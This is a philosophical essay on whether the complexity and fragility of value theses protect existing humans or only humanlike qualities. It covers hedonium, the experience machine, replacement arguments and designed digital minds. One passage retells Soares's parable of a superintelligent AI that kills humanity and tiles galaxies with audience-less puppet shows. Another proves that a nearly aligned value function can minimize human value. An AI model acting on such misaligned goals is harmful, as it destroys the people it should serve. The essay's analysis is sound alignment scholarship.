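# Whether the complexity-of-value view protects humans or only humanlike values

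## What complexity of value says and what it leaves open about humans

Complexity of value is the thesis that human values contain too much information for any short rule or formula to capture. A companion thesis, the fragility of value, holds that a future optimized for values that lack even one important part could lose nearly all its worth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI) who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed both theses on the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong in the late 2000s. Both are now a standard part of the case that AI alignment, the task of giving AI systems the goals people want them to have, is hard.

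Both theses are about values, though they are easily read as being about humans too. Yudkowsky and the theorists close to him fear an AI that kills everyone, but they welcome posthumans, strange new minds and uploads (copies of biological brains that run on computers). These attitudes are consistent if what matters about humans is a set of qualities that other beings could also have. But then it is unclear what would count against a future in which other beings have those qualities and humans are gone. This problem comes up in cases as different as a universe of pure pleasure and a voluntary handover of the world to AI. To address it, we need to know fairly exactly what the two theses claim.

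### How much information human values contain

Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* (2016) states the thesis in terms of a programming task. Suppose a programmer has to write an AI that will do the right thing, and the AI cannot look at humans again or take their advice once it is finished. According to the thesis, the AI's preferences would have to contain a large amount of data, and an AI with simple preferences would not act acceptably.

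Information here is measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has very low complexity, because a one-line program prints it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. For values, the object is a function that takes a description of a possible future and returns a number for how good that future is. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin described the measure independently in the mid-1960s, and no algorithm can compute it in general, as *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) gives the theorem that switching programming languages changes the complexity by at most a constant that does not depend on the object, so the choice of language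 matters little.

The evidence that human values score high on this measure comes mostly from failed attempts to shorten the list of them. Yudkowsky uses the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, which includes life, consciousness, health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. To test whether one entry is only a means to another, as freedom might be to happiness, he imagines a very powerful optimizer. An AI whose only goal was happiness, and which could make only small changes, might well give people a little more freedom. With enough power, it would instead make a large number of brains set to maximum happiness, and it would have no reason to preserve freedom. If people would still mind losing freedom, it needs its own entry on the list.

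LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* gives a reason to expect this result. Natural selection gave humans many separate drives, which now operate without reference to the reproductive success that once explained them, so nothing in the mind unifies them. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), most of them are also implicit, meaning that people rely on them to make decisions without knowing it. Yudkowsky thinks factual reasoning, by contrast, has a small core (prefer simpler hypotheses, update on evidence) that let a species that evolved to find fruit trees discover general relativity. He thinks value has no such core, and that an AI that handles a few moral problems well may therefore fail on the next one.

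Yudkowsky also has a more abstract argument, which is weaker than it looks. Most strings do not compress. Of all strings 1,000 bytes long, he writes, fewer than 1 in 1,024 shrink to 990 bytes. (The true fraction is far smaller, around 1 in 2⁸⁰, since there are only about 2⁷⁹²⁰ programs of that length to cover 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ strings.) But that count applies to strings picked at random. Human values were produced by a process, and the product of a process can look intricate and still have a short description, namely a description of the process. Yudkowsky concedes that a very small program might pick out human values by re-running entire evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one came out like humanity. He sets this aside because of the computing power it would take and what it would do to the species. The careful version of the thesis is therefore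 about specifications that someone could find and could ethically run.

### What a missing part costs

Fragility is the further claim that an AI missing a small part of the specification of human values could lose most or all of the value. Complexity alone doesn't imply this, because an AI with 95% of a long specification might still produce 95% of the value. Yudkowsky thinks an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness could produce none of the value, for example if the missing bytes were the ones that required somebody conscious to be there. The LessWrong Wiki compares this to dialing a friend's phone number with nine of the ten digits correct, which doesn't reach someone 90% similar to your friend.

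In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill offer a simple model of how this could happen. They treat the value of a future as a product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, rather than a sum, so a single factor near zero brings the total close to zero. If there are five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5, but the expected value of the future is about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others still reaches only 0.034.

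*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general treatment. Let *f* be the value that humans assign to each possible state of the world, and *g* the value function that an AI has after training. Training guarantees that *g* resembles *f*, and the AI then optimizes the world for *g* with increasing power. In one version, the probability that the two functions differ by more than a tolerance α must be below β. However small α and β are, some *g* meets this condition and yet optimizing for it drives human value to its minimum. The proof adds a spike to *g* at the state humans consider worst, narrow enough that the condition still holds. In another version, the AI responds to every attribute humans care about and differs only in how it weighs them against each other. For some choice of weights, it ends up at whichever efficient outcome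 humans rate lowest.

These proofs show that bad value functions exist. Cross and colleagues stress that they do not show that training is likely to produce one, and describe the spike as not particularly natural. Katja Grace raised a related doubt in *But exactly how complex and fragile* (2019). The stock examples of fragility are handwritten specifications that leave out something enormous, such as consciousness, which she likens to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A system that learned from many examples would make different kinds of errors, and she guesses that they would destroy much less.

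Her doubt is about how dangerous an imperfect AI would be. Humans have the same role in the argument whether or not she is right. They assign the values in *f*, but the mathematics does not require the states that *f* scores highly to contain any humans.

### Where humans appear in "Value is Fragile"

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), the essay that gave the fragility thesis its name, has the same structure. It claims that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals." (Metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people revise their morals.) Yudkowsky then imagines someone who finds this provincial and would happily leave the galaxy to agents nothing like us. He agrees with the objector about the agents, and expects that if things go well, there will be a civilization of beings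 who look nothing like him and whose life stories he could never understand. But he denies that just any goal system would produce such a civilization. He thinks that without the inheritance from human morals and metamorals, the result would be a dull universe tiled with paperclips.

Near the end he sets out what he takes the objector to want too. It is a short list:

- sentient beings,
- who have enjoyable experiences,
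- which are not the same experience over and over,
- and which connect to something real beyond the pleasant feelings themselves,
- and who learn, discover and choose freely.

The details he leaves to fun theory, his account of what would make very long and greatly enhanced lives worth living.

The central claim mentions humans as the source of the values, but the list of values does not include them. Any sentient being that led a varied, enjoyable and freely chosen life in contact with reality would satisfy every item on it. The list is only half a dozen phrases long, so the omission is weak evidence by itself, but there is other evidence. *Unpicking Extinction*, a survey of opinions about the end of humanity, reports Yudkowsky's clarification that his view does not depend on preserving biological humans. It also quotes him on the kind of prediction about AI that he would accept as a serious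 answer to his worries, in which the future's inhabitants raise every human who asks, and only those who ask, to equality with themselves. So he does care what happens to the people alive now, but that concern is separate from the two theses about value and does not follow from either.

*No Easy Eutopia*, by Moorhouse and MacAskill, defines extinction as an outcome in which the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. Under this definition, the end of humanity does not count as extinction if there is such a successor.

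### Specifiers and bearers

A *specifier* is someone whose mind supplies the standard for judging futures, whether or not that person exists in them. For example, a person who writes a will is a specifier for her estate, because her wishes determine who gets the house even though she will be dead. A *bearer* is someone whose existence or life is itself part of what makes a future good.

A small example shows how the roles can come apart. Let *x* be a complete possible future. Let *Q*(*x*) be its score for the qualities on Yudkowsky's list, by whatever long formula human brains turn out to contain. Let *H*(*x*) be the share of existing humans who live on in *x* in the way they want, so that *H* runs from 0 to 1. Now take two candidates for the value function *U* that an ideal scientist might read off human brains:

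*U*₁(*x*) = *Q*(*x*)

*U*₂(*x*) = *Q*(*x*) + *w* · *H*(*x*), where *w* is some positive weight.

Humans specify both *U*₁ and *U*₂. Under *U*₁, a human who flourishes in *x* is a bearer and adds to *Q*, but on the same terms as any other sentient being who flourishes equally. Only *U*₂ has a term for these particular people. Suppose that they live on in future A, where *Q* is 90, that other beings have replaced them in future B, where *Q* is 100, and that *w* is 20. Then B is better by *U*₁, 100 to 90, but A is better by *U*₂, 110 to 100, because *U*₂ adds *w* when these people live on.

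The length of *U* does not settle which candidate is correct. Suppose *Q* takes a billion bits. The extra term might add only a few lines if the program can refer to existing humans as the people whose brains supplied the function, or a great deal if it has to describe each person separately. *U* could therefore be about a billion bits long with or without a human term. A short function can also have a human term. "Maximize the number of living members of *Homo sapiens*" is a simple goal by these standards, and only humans would bear its value, but they would live in conditions that no one would choose.

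The fragility of value doesn't settle whether existing humans are protected, either. Yudkowsky claims in *Value is Fragile* that some single omissions from human values would leave the future worthless, but he says explicitly that others would not. His examples of omissions that would are novelty, real referents and subjective experience. If *H*, the survival of existing humans, is an added term, a future without them loses its weight, *w*, and keeps the rest of its value. If *H* is a factor, so that *U*₃ = *Q* · *H*, the same future is worth nothing. Both value functions are complex and can be fragile.

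We have decent reason to expect something like *H* in any honest reading of human brains. Love and friendship are on Frankena's list, and people who love someone usually would not trade that person for a better match. But we have to learn this by looking at what people value, because it does not follow from their values being complicated. Even a human term may not protect anybody for long, since *H* cannot rise above 1, while *Q* may grow with the resources available. On *U*₂, future B overtakes future A once its *Q* passes 110.

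### The replacement argument

That last observation is close to an argument that humans should be replaced. The replacement argument holds that if other beings would realize more value with the same resources, it would be better for them to exist in our place. Shiller gives a full version in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every morally relevant respect, including consciousness, love and creativity, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human vices and ailments. He also holds that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations where we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if that changes who will exist. Land, energy and materials are finite, and artificial creatures could use them to live better lives than humans can. He therefore concludes that we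 should engineer our own extinction and let them have the resources.

Under Shiller's proposal, humanity would end through generational replacement or by gradually dwindling, in relative comfort and without anyone being killed or coerced. He leaves open whether we would do wrong by refusing. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom connect the prospect of digital minds with Robert Nozick's "utility monsters", imaginary beings who gain so much more from resources than others lose that utilitarianism seems to require everyone else's sacrifice.

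Complexity of value offers little resistance here. It rules out crude replacements, such as a successor population that had only pleasure or only intelligence, because they would lack other things on the list. But Shiller assumes that his creatures have everything on the list. When he considers the objection that struggle and imperfection make human lives better, he answers that designers could build in the right amount of those too. More generally, something other than a human could have any quality that a specification can describe.

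Which beings realize "more value" depends in part on what makes a life go well. Hedonists think only the felt quality of experience does, with pleasure making a life better and suffering making it worse. Desire theorists think a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that the three theories have similar practical implications today, because money, education and health are useful on all of them, but that they would diverge for a civilization able to design its own inhabitants. Complexity of value fits best with an objective-list theory, or with a desire theory on which people want many different things. A hedonist can still accept it as a description of human preferences while denying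 that all those preferences matter morally, a position the LessWrong Wiki acknowledges is coherent.

McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, argues that whether people are replaceable depends on the form of the moral theory. If he is right, the correct theory of well-being would not block the replacement argument. An impersonal theory counts good lives wherever they occur, including lives that exist only because of the choice in question, so it implies that people are replaceable whether the good is pleasure, satisfied desire or anything else. A narrow individual-affecting theory counts only effects that are better or worse for those who exist, or will exist, whatever one chooses. It gives no reason to create replacements, even if it is hedonist, but McMahan rejects it because it also gives no reason against creating someone whose life would be nothing but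 misery.

### Four grounds for protecting humans

If the qualities do not protect humans, something else has to do so. The four plausible candidates differ a good deal in whom they protect and from what.

**Killing wrongs its victims.** McMahan thinks the best way to deny that people are replaceable is to accept moral constraints against harming and killing those who have done nothing to make themselves liable to it. Such a constraint forbids killing one person to make room for a happier one, even if total happiness would rise. McMahan doubts that any constraint is absolute and allows that extreme conditions could override this one. But the constraint does not rule out the route Shiller describes, in which people die of old age and leave the world to artificial heirs, because no one is killed.

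**Existing people want to go on living.** Peter Singer, while he was a preference utilitarian, used this to explain why persons are not replaceable: killing someone who wants to live frustrates a desire, and a new birth does not make up for that. The legal philosopher Herbert Hart asked why newly created desires could not take its place. Singer answered that a new desire is like a debt, which satisfaction merely cancels. McMahan objects that satisfying a desire would then never be a positive good, and that if well-being consisted in satisfied desires, no life could be worth living. He keeps the underlying idea but bases it on a person's interest in her own future. That interest is strong because her future will contain much that is good for her and because she has close psychological ties to the self who will enjoy it, and it outweighs the reason to create someone else. This protects people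 well against one-for-one replacement, but it may not protect them against replacement by a very large number of excellent new lives, which is why McMahan resorts to constraints. The protection also depends on what people want, so it is weaker for anyone who is content to stop living.

**Particular people have a value no substitute has.** Singer, in *Taking Life* (2011), describes a way of thinking on which sentient beings are like receptacles for something precious, and a broken one is no loss if its contents pass to another without spilling. He warns against taking the metaphor too seriously, since experiences cannot exist apart from someone who has them. Chappell's example in *Value Receptacles* is a utilitarian who can save only one of two poison victims and feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. Her mistake is to treat total welfare as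 the only thing of value, when on Chappell's view each person's interests are a separate final value. In the notation above, *H* would split into some eight billion terms, one per living person. This explains why even the most favorable exchange loses something. It may not forbid the exchange, because Chappell is defending a form of utilitarianism, and a larger total can still outweigh separate values.

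**Humans are the only reliable carriers of the values.** This is the only reason for protecting humans that comes directly from *Value is Fragile*. Improving human morals, rather than just changing them, requires a criterion of improvement, which Yudkowsky locates in "our brains alone". If those brains were destroyed, nothing would remain that would work toward a good future or restore one. This reason is instrumental, so it is strong while humans are the only reliable carriers of the values and has no force once they aren't. It is also the basis for preferring human descendants to AI with other values, on the argument that only the descendants would inherit the criterion.

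The premise looks less secure than it did in 2009. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* discusses whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues should now think alignment is easier than they once did, given that the language model GPT-4 seemed to follow human directions and keep within moral constraints fairly well. A model that learned from a vast amount of human writing is compatible with complexity of value, because the thesis says that the finished AI must contain a large amount of data, and training on human writing is one way to put it there. But such a model does suggest that a good deal of information about human values now exists outside human heads. Yudkowsky's carriers must also want what that information describes and act on it. If some AI came to do that as dependably as people do, the argument for protecting humans as carriers would apply equally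 to the AI and would give no reason to prefer the humans.

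## A universe filled with hedonium

Hedonium is matter arranged to produce the most pleasure from a given amount of resources. According to the EA Forum's *Hedonium*, Carl Shulman introduced the word in a 2012 essay, along with dolorium, its counterpart for pain. In the extreme case, a civilization or an AI turns every planet and star it can reach into hedonium. Nothing there suffers, and no other use of the same matter could produce as much pleasure. There are no humans, because human bodies turn energy into pleasure very inefficiently.

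It is hard to say what hedonium would feel like. Knutsson (2017) points out that a hedonistic utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of pleasure minus pain, would optimize the hardware for that sum and not for intensity. It might run a few ecstatic minds or a vast number of mildly pleased ones, whichever produced the larger sum per joule. The pleasure need not belong to a life. If the pleasant state that took the least energy were a parent's relief at finding a lost child, hedonium could be endless copies of one second of that relief, without any child having existed. Knutsson also doubts that pleasure comes in units that anyone could add up this way. Yudkowsky's case against hedonium doesn't depend on what it would feel like, since he can grant that it would contain as much pleasure as its defenders claim.

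*Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?* reports that some effective altruists, people who try to do the most good they can with their resources, see hedonium and similar futures as highly positive, though the post's author does not. The idea behind this view is older than computers. Kraut (2024) discusses "McTaggart's oyster", a creature that feels no pain and only the mildest pleasure but lives for a very long time. According to the thesis he names after McTaggart, the oyster will eventually have had more well-being than the best human life of normal length. If well-being is pleasure multiplied by time, an oyster with a thousandth of a happy person's pleasure overtakes that person's 90-year life after 90,000 years. The argument for hedonium multiplies pleasure by the amount of matter instead of the number of years.

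### Three minds that each lack one thing

To show how a single omission can ruin a future, *Value is Fragile* describes three minds that each have nearly all of human values but lack one part.

The first mind does not get bored, and it spends the rest of time replaying a single highly optimized experience. Suppose each experience *e* has a worth *v*(*e*) per unit of resources, and repetitions count in full. A mind with *R* units of resources does best by finding the experience *e\** with the highest worth and spending everything on it, for a total of *R* · *v*(*e\**). Any variety lowers the total, however long and detailed *v* is. The best experience might be an afternoon with friends, music and a discovery, and the mind would still repeat that afternoon until its resources ran out. Humans avoid this because they also care about the whole series of experiences, which makes the thousandth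 copy worth less than the first.

That preference depends on what counts as a copy. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) observes that a video game level doesn't become new when its pixels change color slightly, and that nobody should want to get bored with breathing. He suggests that very low-level activities (breathing, switching transistors) and very high-level ones (learning from evidence, caring about sentient minds) can repeat forever. Novelty matters at the levels in between, where an activity is new if it teaches something that earlier insights did not cover. The economist Robin Hanson asked in a comment whether this was the human concept of boredom or only Yudkowsky's. He wrote that plenty of people are happy to keep winning by the same approach year after year, and want a new car mainly for the status. Hanson may well be right about how much novelty people want, but wanting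 less novelty is very different from wanting to repeat the same afternoon forever.

The second mind knows which feelings humans most enjoy, but not that the feelings should be about anything. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, though it has done none of these things. It also falsely feels that its experiences are extremely novel.

Conversely, the third mind values everything humans value except subjective experience, so it makes genuine discoveries but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he does not quite know whether such a mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him somewhat.

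Hedonium has the defects of the first two minds but also much of what the third lacks. In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky explains why feeling isn't enough. He recounts a conversation in which the futurist Greg Stock predicted that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would replace the real thing because they would be more fun. Yudkowsky said he would make sure never to take them. He thinks the full value of a discovery requires both a real discovery and a person who takes joy in it. He would also place no value on a screensaver that made beautiful pictures in a closed room where no one ever saw them.

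Even if a universe of hedonium lacks "full value", pleasure alone could still have some value. Suppose that, per unit of matter, hedonium is worth a thousandth as much as flourishing lives. Turning a galaxy into hedonium would then waste nearly all of its potential value, but ten thousand galaxies of hedonium would still be worth ten times as much as one galaxy of flourishing people. Hedonium is worth nothing in any quantity only if the values of pleasure and the other goods are multiplied together, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's model, so that a zero for any one of them makes the total zero. Yudkowsky needs this assumption to claim that a hedonium universe is no better than an empty one, but not to claim that it loses nearly all of the value the universe could have had.

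### Nozick's machine

Yudkowsky describes the second mind as having become "its own experience machine." In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined a device that would give people any experience they wanted. They would choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Unaware of the tank, they would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend.

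Nozick thought we would not plug in, for three reasons. First, we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. Second, we want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is not brave, kind, or any other particular sort of person. Third, the machine limits us to a reality that people made, with no contact with anything deeper. Other machines might fill some of these gaps. One could turn a person into whoever she wished to be, and another could produce any result in the world that she would have produced. Nozick found it disturbing that such machines would live our lives for us. He suggested that we may want to live our lives ourselves, in contact with reality.

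Nozick asks which life to choose for oneself, but to judge hedonium we have to decide what is worth making. A person who considers plugging in already has friends and plans, and may refuse because she would lose them. The second mind gives up nothing, since it never wanted anything beyond its feelings, and hedonium may not contain anyone who could have wanted more.

Nozick and Yudkowsky also disagree about where the standard comes from. Nozick later held, in 1989, that connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it. For Yudkowsky, the standard is in human brains, and the second mind makes no mistake by its own standard. But neither gives a reason why the one in contact with reality should be human. Nozick leaves open whether the things besides experience that matter to people might also matter for other animals.

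### Is the distaste for hedonium a bias?

A hedonist can answer that pleasure is the only thing that makes a life good, so people who find hedonium horrible are mistaken. She then has to explain why the mistake is so common. The usual explanation is bias, and experiments on Nozick's experience machine give it some support. In a study by Dan Weijers, 84% of participants declined to plug in, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. About a third of those who declined seemed to ignore the terms of the thought experiment, for example by worrying that the machine would break down.

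Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argues that the best explanation for the refusals is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. One way to test this is to reverse the choice. In one version of Felipe De Brigard's test, which asked people to imagine that they were already living in a machine, only 13% chose to leave for reality. Weijers tried to reduce the bias further by asking about a stranger who had already spent half her life in a machine and had enjoyed herself most while in it, and 55% chose the machine for her.

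Yudkowsky thinks that pills make the separate value of real discovery clearer, but when Hindriks and Douven replaced the experience machine with an experience pill, the share of people who chose pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that people who take such a pill still perceive the world as before, so they give up feelings that fit their situation, not reality as a whole. Stock's pill would take away something close to that. About half of people may not share the intuition that Yudkowsky finds obvious.

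These results undermine the experience machine as an argument against hedonism, but they are only weak evidence for hedonism. If people cared only about pleasure once the bias was gone, far more than 55% should have chosen the machine for the stranger. Roger Crisp and Eden Lin each avoid the switch between lives by comparing two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside, one real and one in a machine. A hedonist has to say that the lives are equally good for the people who live them, but most of us seem to think the real one is better. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that moral considerations distort this judgment, because the real life contributes something to the world and the other does not.

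That reply is reasonable in a debate about well-being, where the only question is what is good for the person. It does not help a hedonist who wants to fill the universe with hedonium, because what is worth bringing about is a moral question. But the comparison shows at most that reality matters when the amounts of pleasure are equal, and hedonium offers enormously more pleasure than any civilization. Rejecting hedonium requires thinking that the other goods matter a lot, and none of these experiments measures how much they matter.

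One reader of *In Praise of Boredom* accepted the hedonist conclusion. He saw no reason not to collapse into "orgasmium", another name for hedonium, at least once we had met our other obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere. Complexity of value does not refute this view, since a hedonist can accept it as a description of human preferences.

### Would any capable mind get bored?

In November 2025 John David Pressman, who works on AI agents built from language models, objected to treating boredom as a value that a mind could simply lack, as the argument so far has done. He thinks Yudkowsky treats boredom as one more preference, like a liking for the taste of fat, and that it is more like a part of the learning machinery. A model that generates each step from the steps before it tends to get stuck in a loop, because every repetition makes the next one more likely. A working agent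 needs something that detects the loop and breaks it. On this account, human boredom is loop prevention over several timescales, or perhaps a drive to explore more when learning slows down. Pressman thinks capable agents would almost certainly have some version of it, and he puts the chance that AI successors would get bored in a way we could value at roughly 90%.

Research on humans offers some support for this. Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, suggest that because seeking information is so fundamental to learning, people may have come to value it for its own sake and to find activities that yield no information unpleasant. They allow that this could happen through evolution or through an individual's development. If development is enough, a trained AI might acquire the same taste without having evolved.

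The best reply is *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that any capable mind has to explore, but deny that it has to enjoy exploring or continue once there is little left to gain. Their example is a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and can't calculate the best recipe in advance. It might use up a galaxy trying every plausible kind once. Then it would turn the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that kind until the end of time.

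A simple model shows how lopsided the split can be. Suppose the quality of each new recipe is a random number between 0 and 1, and the best so far scores *m*. Trying a new recipe loses *m* − ½ on average compared with eating the best one again. With probability 1 − *m* the new recipe is better, by (1 − *m*)/2 on average, and the improvement then applies to all *N* cheesecakes still to come. The mind should therefore keep experimenting only while

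*N*(1 − *m*)²/2 > *m* − ½.

For large *N*, the mind stops trying new recipes when *m* is within about 1/√*N* of perfect, which takes roughly √*N* attempts. With a trillion cheesecakes to make, it tries about a million recipes and repeats the best one for the other 999,999 million.

In the model, the mind wants only tasty cheesecake, an assumption Pressman would reject. If training makes novelty one of the things an agent wants, the agent has a reason to keep exploring even when exploring no longer serves its other goals. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language models may end up with some useful strategies mixed into their basic goals, as humans did. They think a mind able to redesign itself might well replace such a drive with a more efficient calculation, though they do not claim that every mind would. A reader of Pressman's essay, *Varieties of Doom*, complained that it lacked nuance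 about what is convergent (likely to arise in many different minds) and what is contingent. That criticism seems right about boredom. Many different minds would probably develop a way to avoid getting stuck in loops, but that is much less than wanting a steady supply of new insights. Pressman acknowledges that we would not value some versions of boredom.

Hedonium poses another problem for Pressman's argument, because the mind that builds it need not be the one that feels the pleasure. A designer who is easily bored can still design a factory that makes a billion identical bolts. Similarly, an AI might be excellent at preventing loops in its own thinking and still fill the galaxies with copies of one pleasant second. Pressman gives a good reason to doubt that a capable agent would spend eternity in a loop itself, but he would need a further argument that it would want variety in the lives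 of the beings it makes.

### Puppet shows without an audience

Some people who dislike the repetition in hedonium conclude that what they value is complexity. Soares wrote a parable against this view in 2023, which appears in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* from If Anyone Builds It. An AI engineer says he doubts that an AI's values would be simple, and calls this good news, because he values complexity and likes to see things achieve complex goals. At that moment, the AI he is training becomes superintelligent. It burns every human for fuel, and later the young alien civilizations around other stars. Then it builds galaxy after galaxy of puppet shows, in which vaguely human-shaped figures perform dances that satisfy drives the AI acquired in training.

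Nobody watches the shows. The AI never had feelings, and long ago it had unfeeling machines take it apart. But no two of the puppets' utterances are alike, and many depend chaotically on small details of their surroundings, so the shows are complex in the technical sense and satisfy the engineer's request.

The parable separates two claims that the phrase "complexity of value" tends to blur. Yudkowsky's thesis is that a description of what humans value has to be long. It does not follow that things with long descriptions are valuable. A universe full of coin-toss records would have an extremely long description and be worth nothing to anyone. Soares's puppets also show that variety isn't enough. Unlike hedonium, they never repeat themselves, but they lack the experience that hedonium has. Yudkowsky and Soares want a fairly specific combination of goods, and a future can miss it by being too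 simple or by being complicated in the wrong way.

They do not think the combination has to be human. *In Praise of Boredom* puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a short list of the most important human qualities, and Yudkowsky says we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just those few. Yudkowsky and Soares also say they care about the welfare of minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours. They call the killing of humanity a grotesque tragedy in its own right, which gives them a second objection to the AI in the parable, one that would hold even if the shows were wonderful and had an enormous audience.

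### Repairing hedonium

The defects listed in the argument against hedonium could be fixed without bringing back any humans. Hedonium never lacked experience, but it consists of identical pleasant seconds. If those seconds were joined into varied lives, in which minds kept learning new things, the repetition would be gone. The minds' feelings could also be connected to something real, so that when one of them felt it had made a discovery or helped a friend, it had. With freedom of choice and whatever else fun theory requires, the result would be a civilization that Yudkowsky has no reason to call dull. That civilization might still be made from the matter that used to be the Earth and everyone on it.

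The value functions from the previous section give the same result. *U*₁ counts only the qualities on Yudkowsky's list, and *U*₂ adds a bonus of up to 20 for the survival of existing humans. The future in which those humans live on scored 90 on the first function and 110 on the second. If hedonium has a quality score of 1, it scores 1 on both, because no humans survive and the bonus is zero. Someone who cares only about the qualities and someone who also cares about these particular people will both reject hedonium by a wide margin, so we can't use this case to determine which function is closer to what humans value. For that, we need a replacement whose quality score is at least as high as ours.

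## A designed population that flourishes more efficiently than humans

Fun theory comes close to a specification for such a replacement, although Yudkowsky wrote it for people who want to imagine a future worth living in. His *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) condenses a long series of essays into advice for novelists and futurists, and much of the advice comes down to seven requirements:

- Life should be challenging. Removing drudgery helps only if it makes room for better work, since making a video game easier doesn't always improve it.
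- It should keep bringing new experiences, preferably ones that teach something. People should also get smarter over time, but no faster than they can adjust to.
- Each individual's life should keep getting better, partly in ways that come as a surprise.
- People should live by their own strength, using their own brains, their own bodies and tools they understand how to build.
- What they do should have lasting consequences. One great video game after another doesn't add up to a life story.
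- They should plan and steer their own futures.
- They should be deeply involved with other minds, which are among the most complicated things anyone deals with, and should not swap them for artificially perfect partners.

Suppose a designer builds beings that meet all seven requirements. They work on problems just beyond their present ability. They live in groups of about 50, the size of an ancestral band, so that many of them can be the best at something. They do all this better than humans do, on a fraction of the land and energy. Yudkowsky's laws use the words "people" and sometimes "human minds", and one law protects human minds from competing with vastly superior ones, but the seven requirements don't mention human bodies or ancestry. Another law, on engaging the senses, explicitly allows for brains and bodies that have changed to suit new surroundings.

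Yudkowsky writes that citizens should not be the pawns of more powerful gods, "still less their sculpted material". This poses a problem for the designer, because a designed population is sculpted material in a fairly literal sense. But the remedy he suggests is to choose good rules at the start, the same for everyone, and then leave individual lives alone. A designer could treat minds the same way, by setting their initial traits and never interfering again. Those minds would be about as free as humans, who didn't choose their initial traits either.

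Two of the requirements, improvement and lasting consequences, restrict the design more, because only an individual who persists can meet them. They exclude hedonium made of separate pleasant seconds. They also exclude deleting a digital mind as soon as a better edition comes out and running the new one on the same hardware, a practice that Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure could encourage. Even so, these requirements describe a good life from beginning to end without specifying whose life it should be, so a world that ends one such life to make room for ten more has more good lives in it.

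### How digital minds could flourish more cheaply

Shulman and Bostrom define a *super-beneficiary* as a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. They describe nine ways to make one, but some would be useless to a designer who accepts fun theory. For example, if well-being consists in getting what one wants, a designer could easily make a mind that wants only for there to be at least fourteen stars. That mind would be perfectly satisfied but have nothing to do.

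Other ways of flourishing more efficiently fit fun theory well. Digital minds would not need farmland, housing or medicine, and Shulman and Bostrom consider the possibility that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, a ratio of 120 to 1. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than humans, and so experience thousands of years in one calendar year. This would take more hardware, at first roughly in proportion to the speed, so thinking faster wouldn't greatly reduce the resources needed for each year of experience. But it would let one individual have a very long life with plenty of room for improvement.

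Yudkowsky complains in his laws that an unskilled torturer can create worse pain in thirty seconds than a skilled lover can create pleasure in thirty minutes. Shulman and Bostrom explain this imbalance by evolution. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, but no single meal or mating has nearly as much at stake per second. Natural selection therefore favored intense pain more than intense pleasure, but a designer would not have to copy that imbalance.

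They also consider goods that depend on more than feelings. On one account, the best achievements meet challenging goals through plans that divide into ever more detailed sub-plans, and a mind whose motivation never flagged could carry out much more elaborate plans than any human. Friendship might reduce to loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history, in which case digital minds could sustain more and deeper friendships for longer. I expect many people would doubt that friendship reduces to these things, but the designer doesn't need it to. She could give her creatures ordinary, complicated friendships and more time for them.

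It would be an odd coincidence if minds of exactly human size and structure were the best at turning resources into well-being. Much of the human cortex, for example, processes detailed visual information, yet blind people are no less aware than anyone else. Shulman and Bostrom allow that human-sized minds might be best on an account that ties well-being to human nature. Yudkowsky's account is not of this kind, because it takes only its standard from humans, and beings of any size could have challenges, discoveries and friends.

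### Shiller's argument for replacement

The case for replacing humans with such beings depends heavily on Shiller's premise that we should greatly benefit future generations when doing so requires little sacrifice from us. He defends it by comparing it to a principle most people already accept, that we should not enrich ourselves in ways that harm future generations far more than they benefit us.

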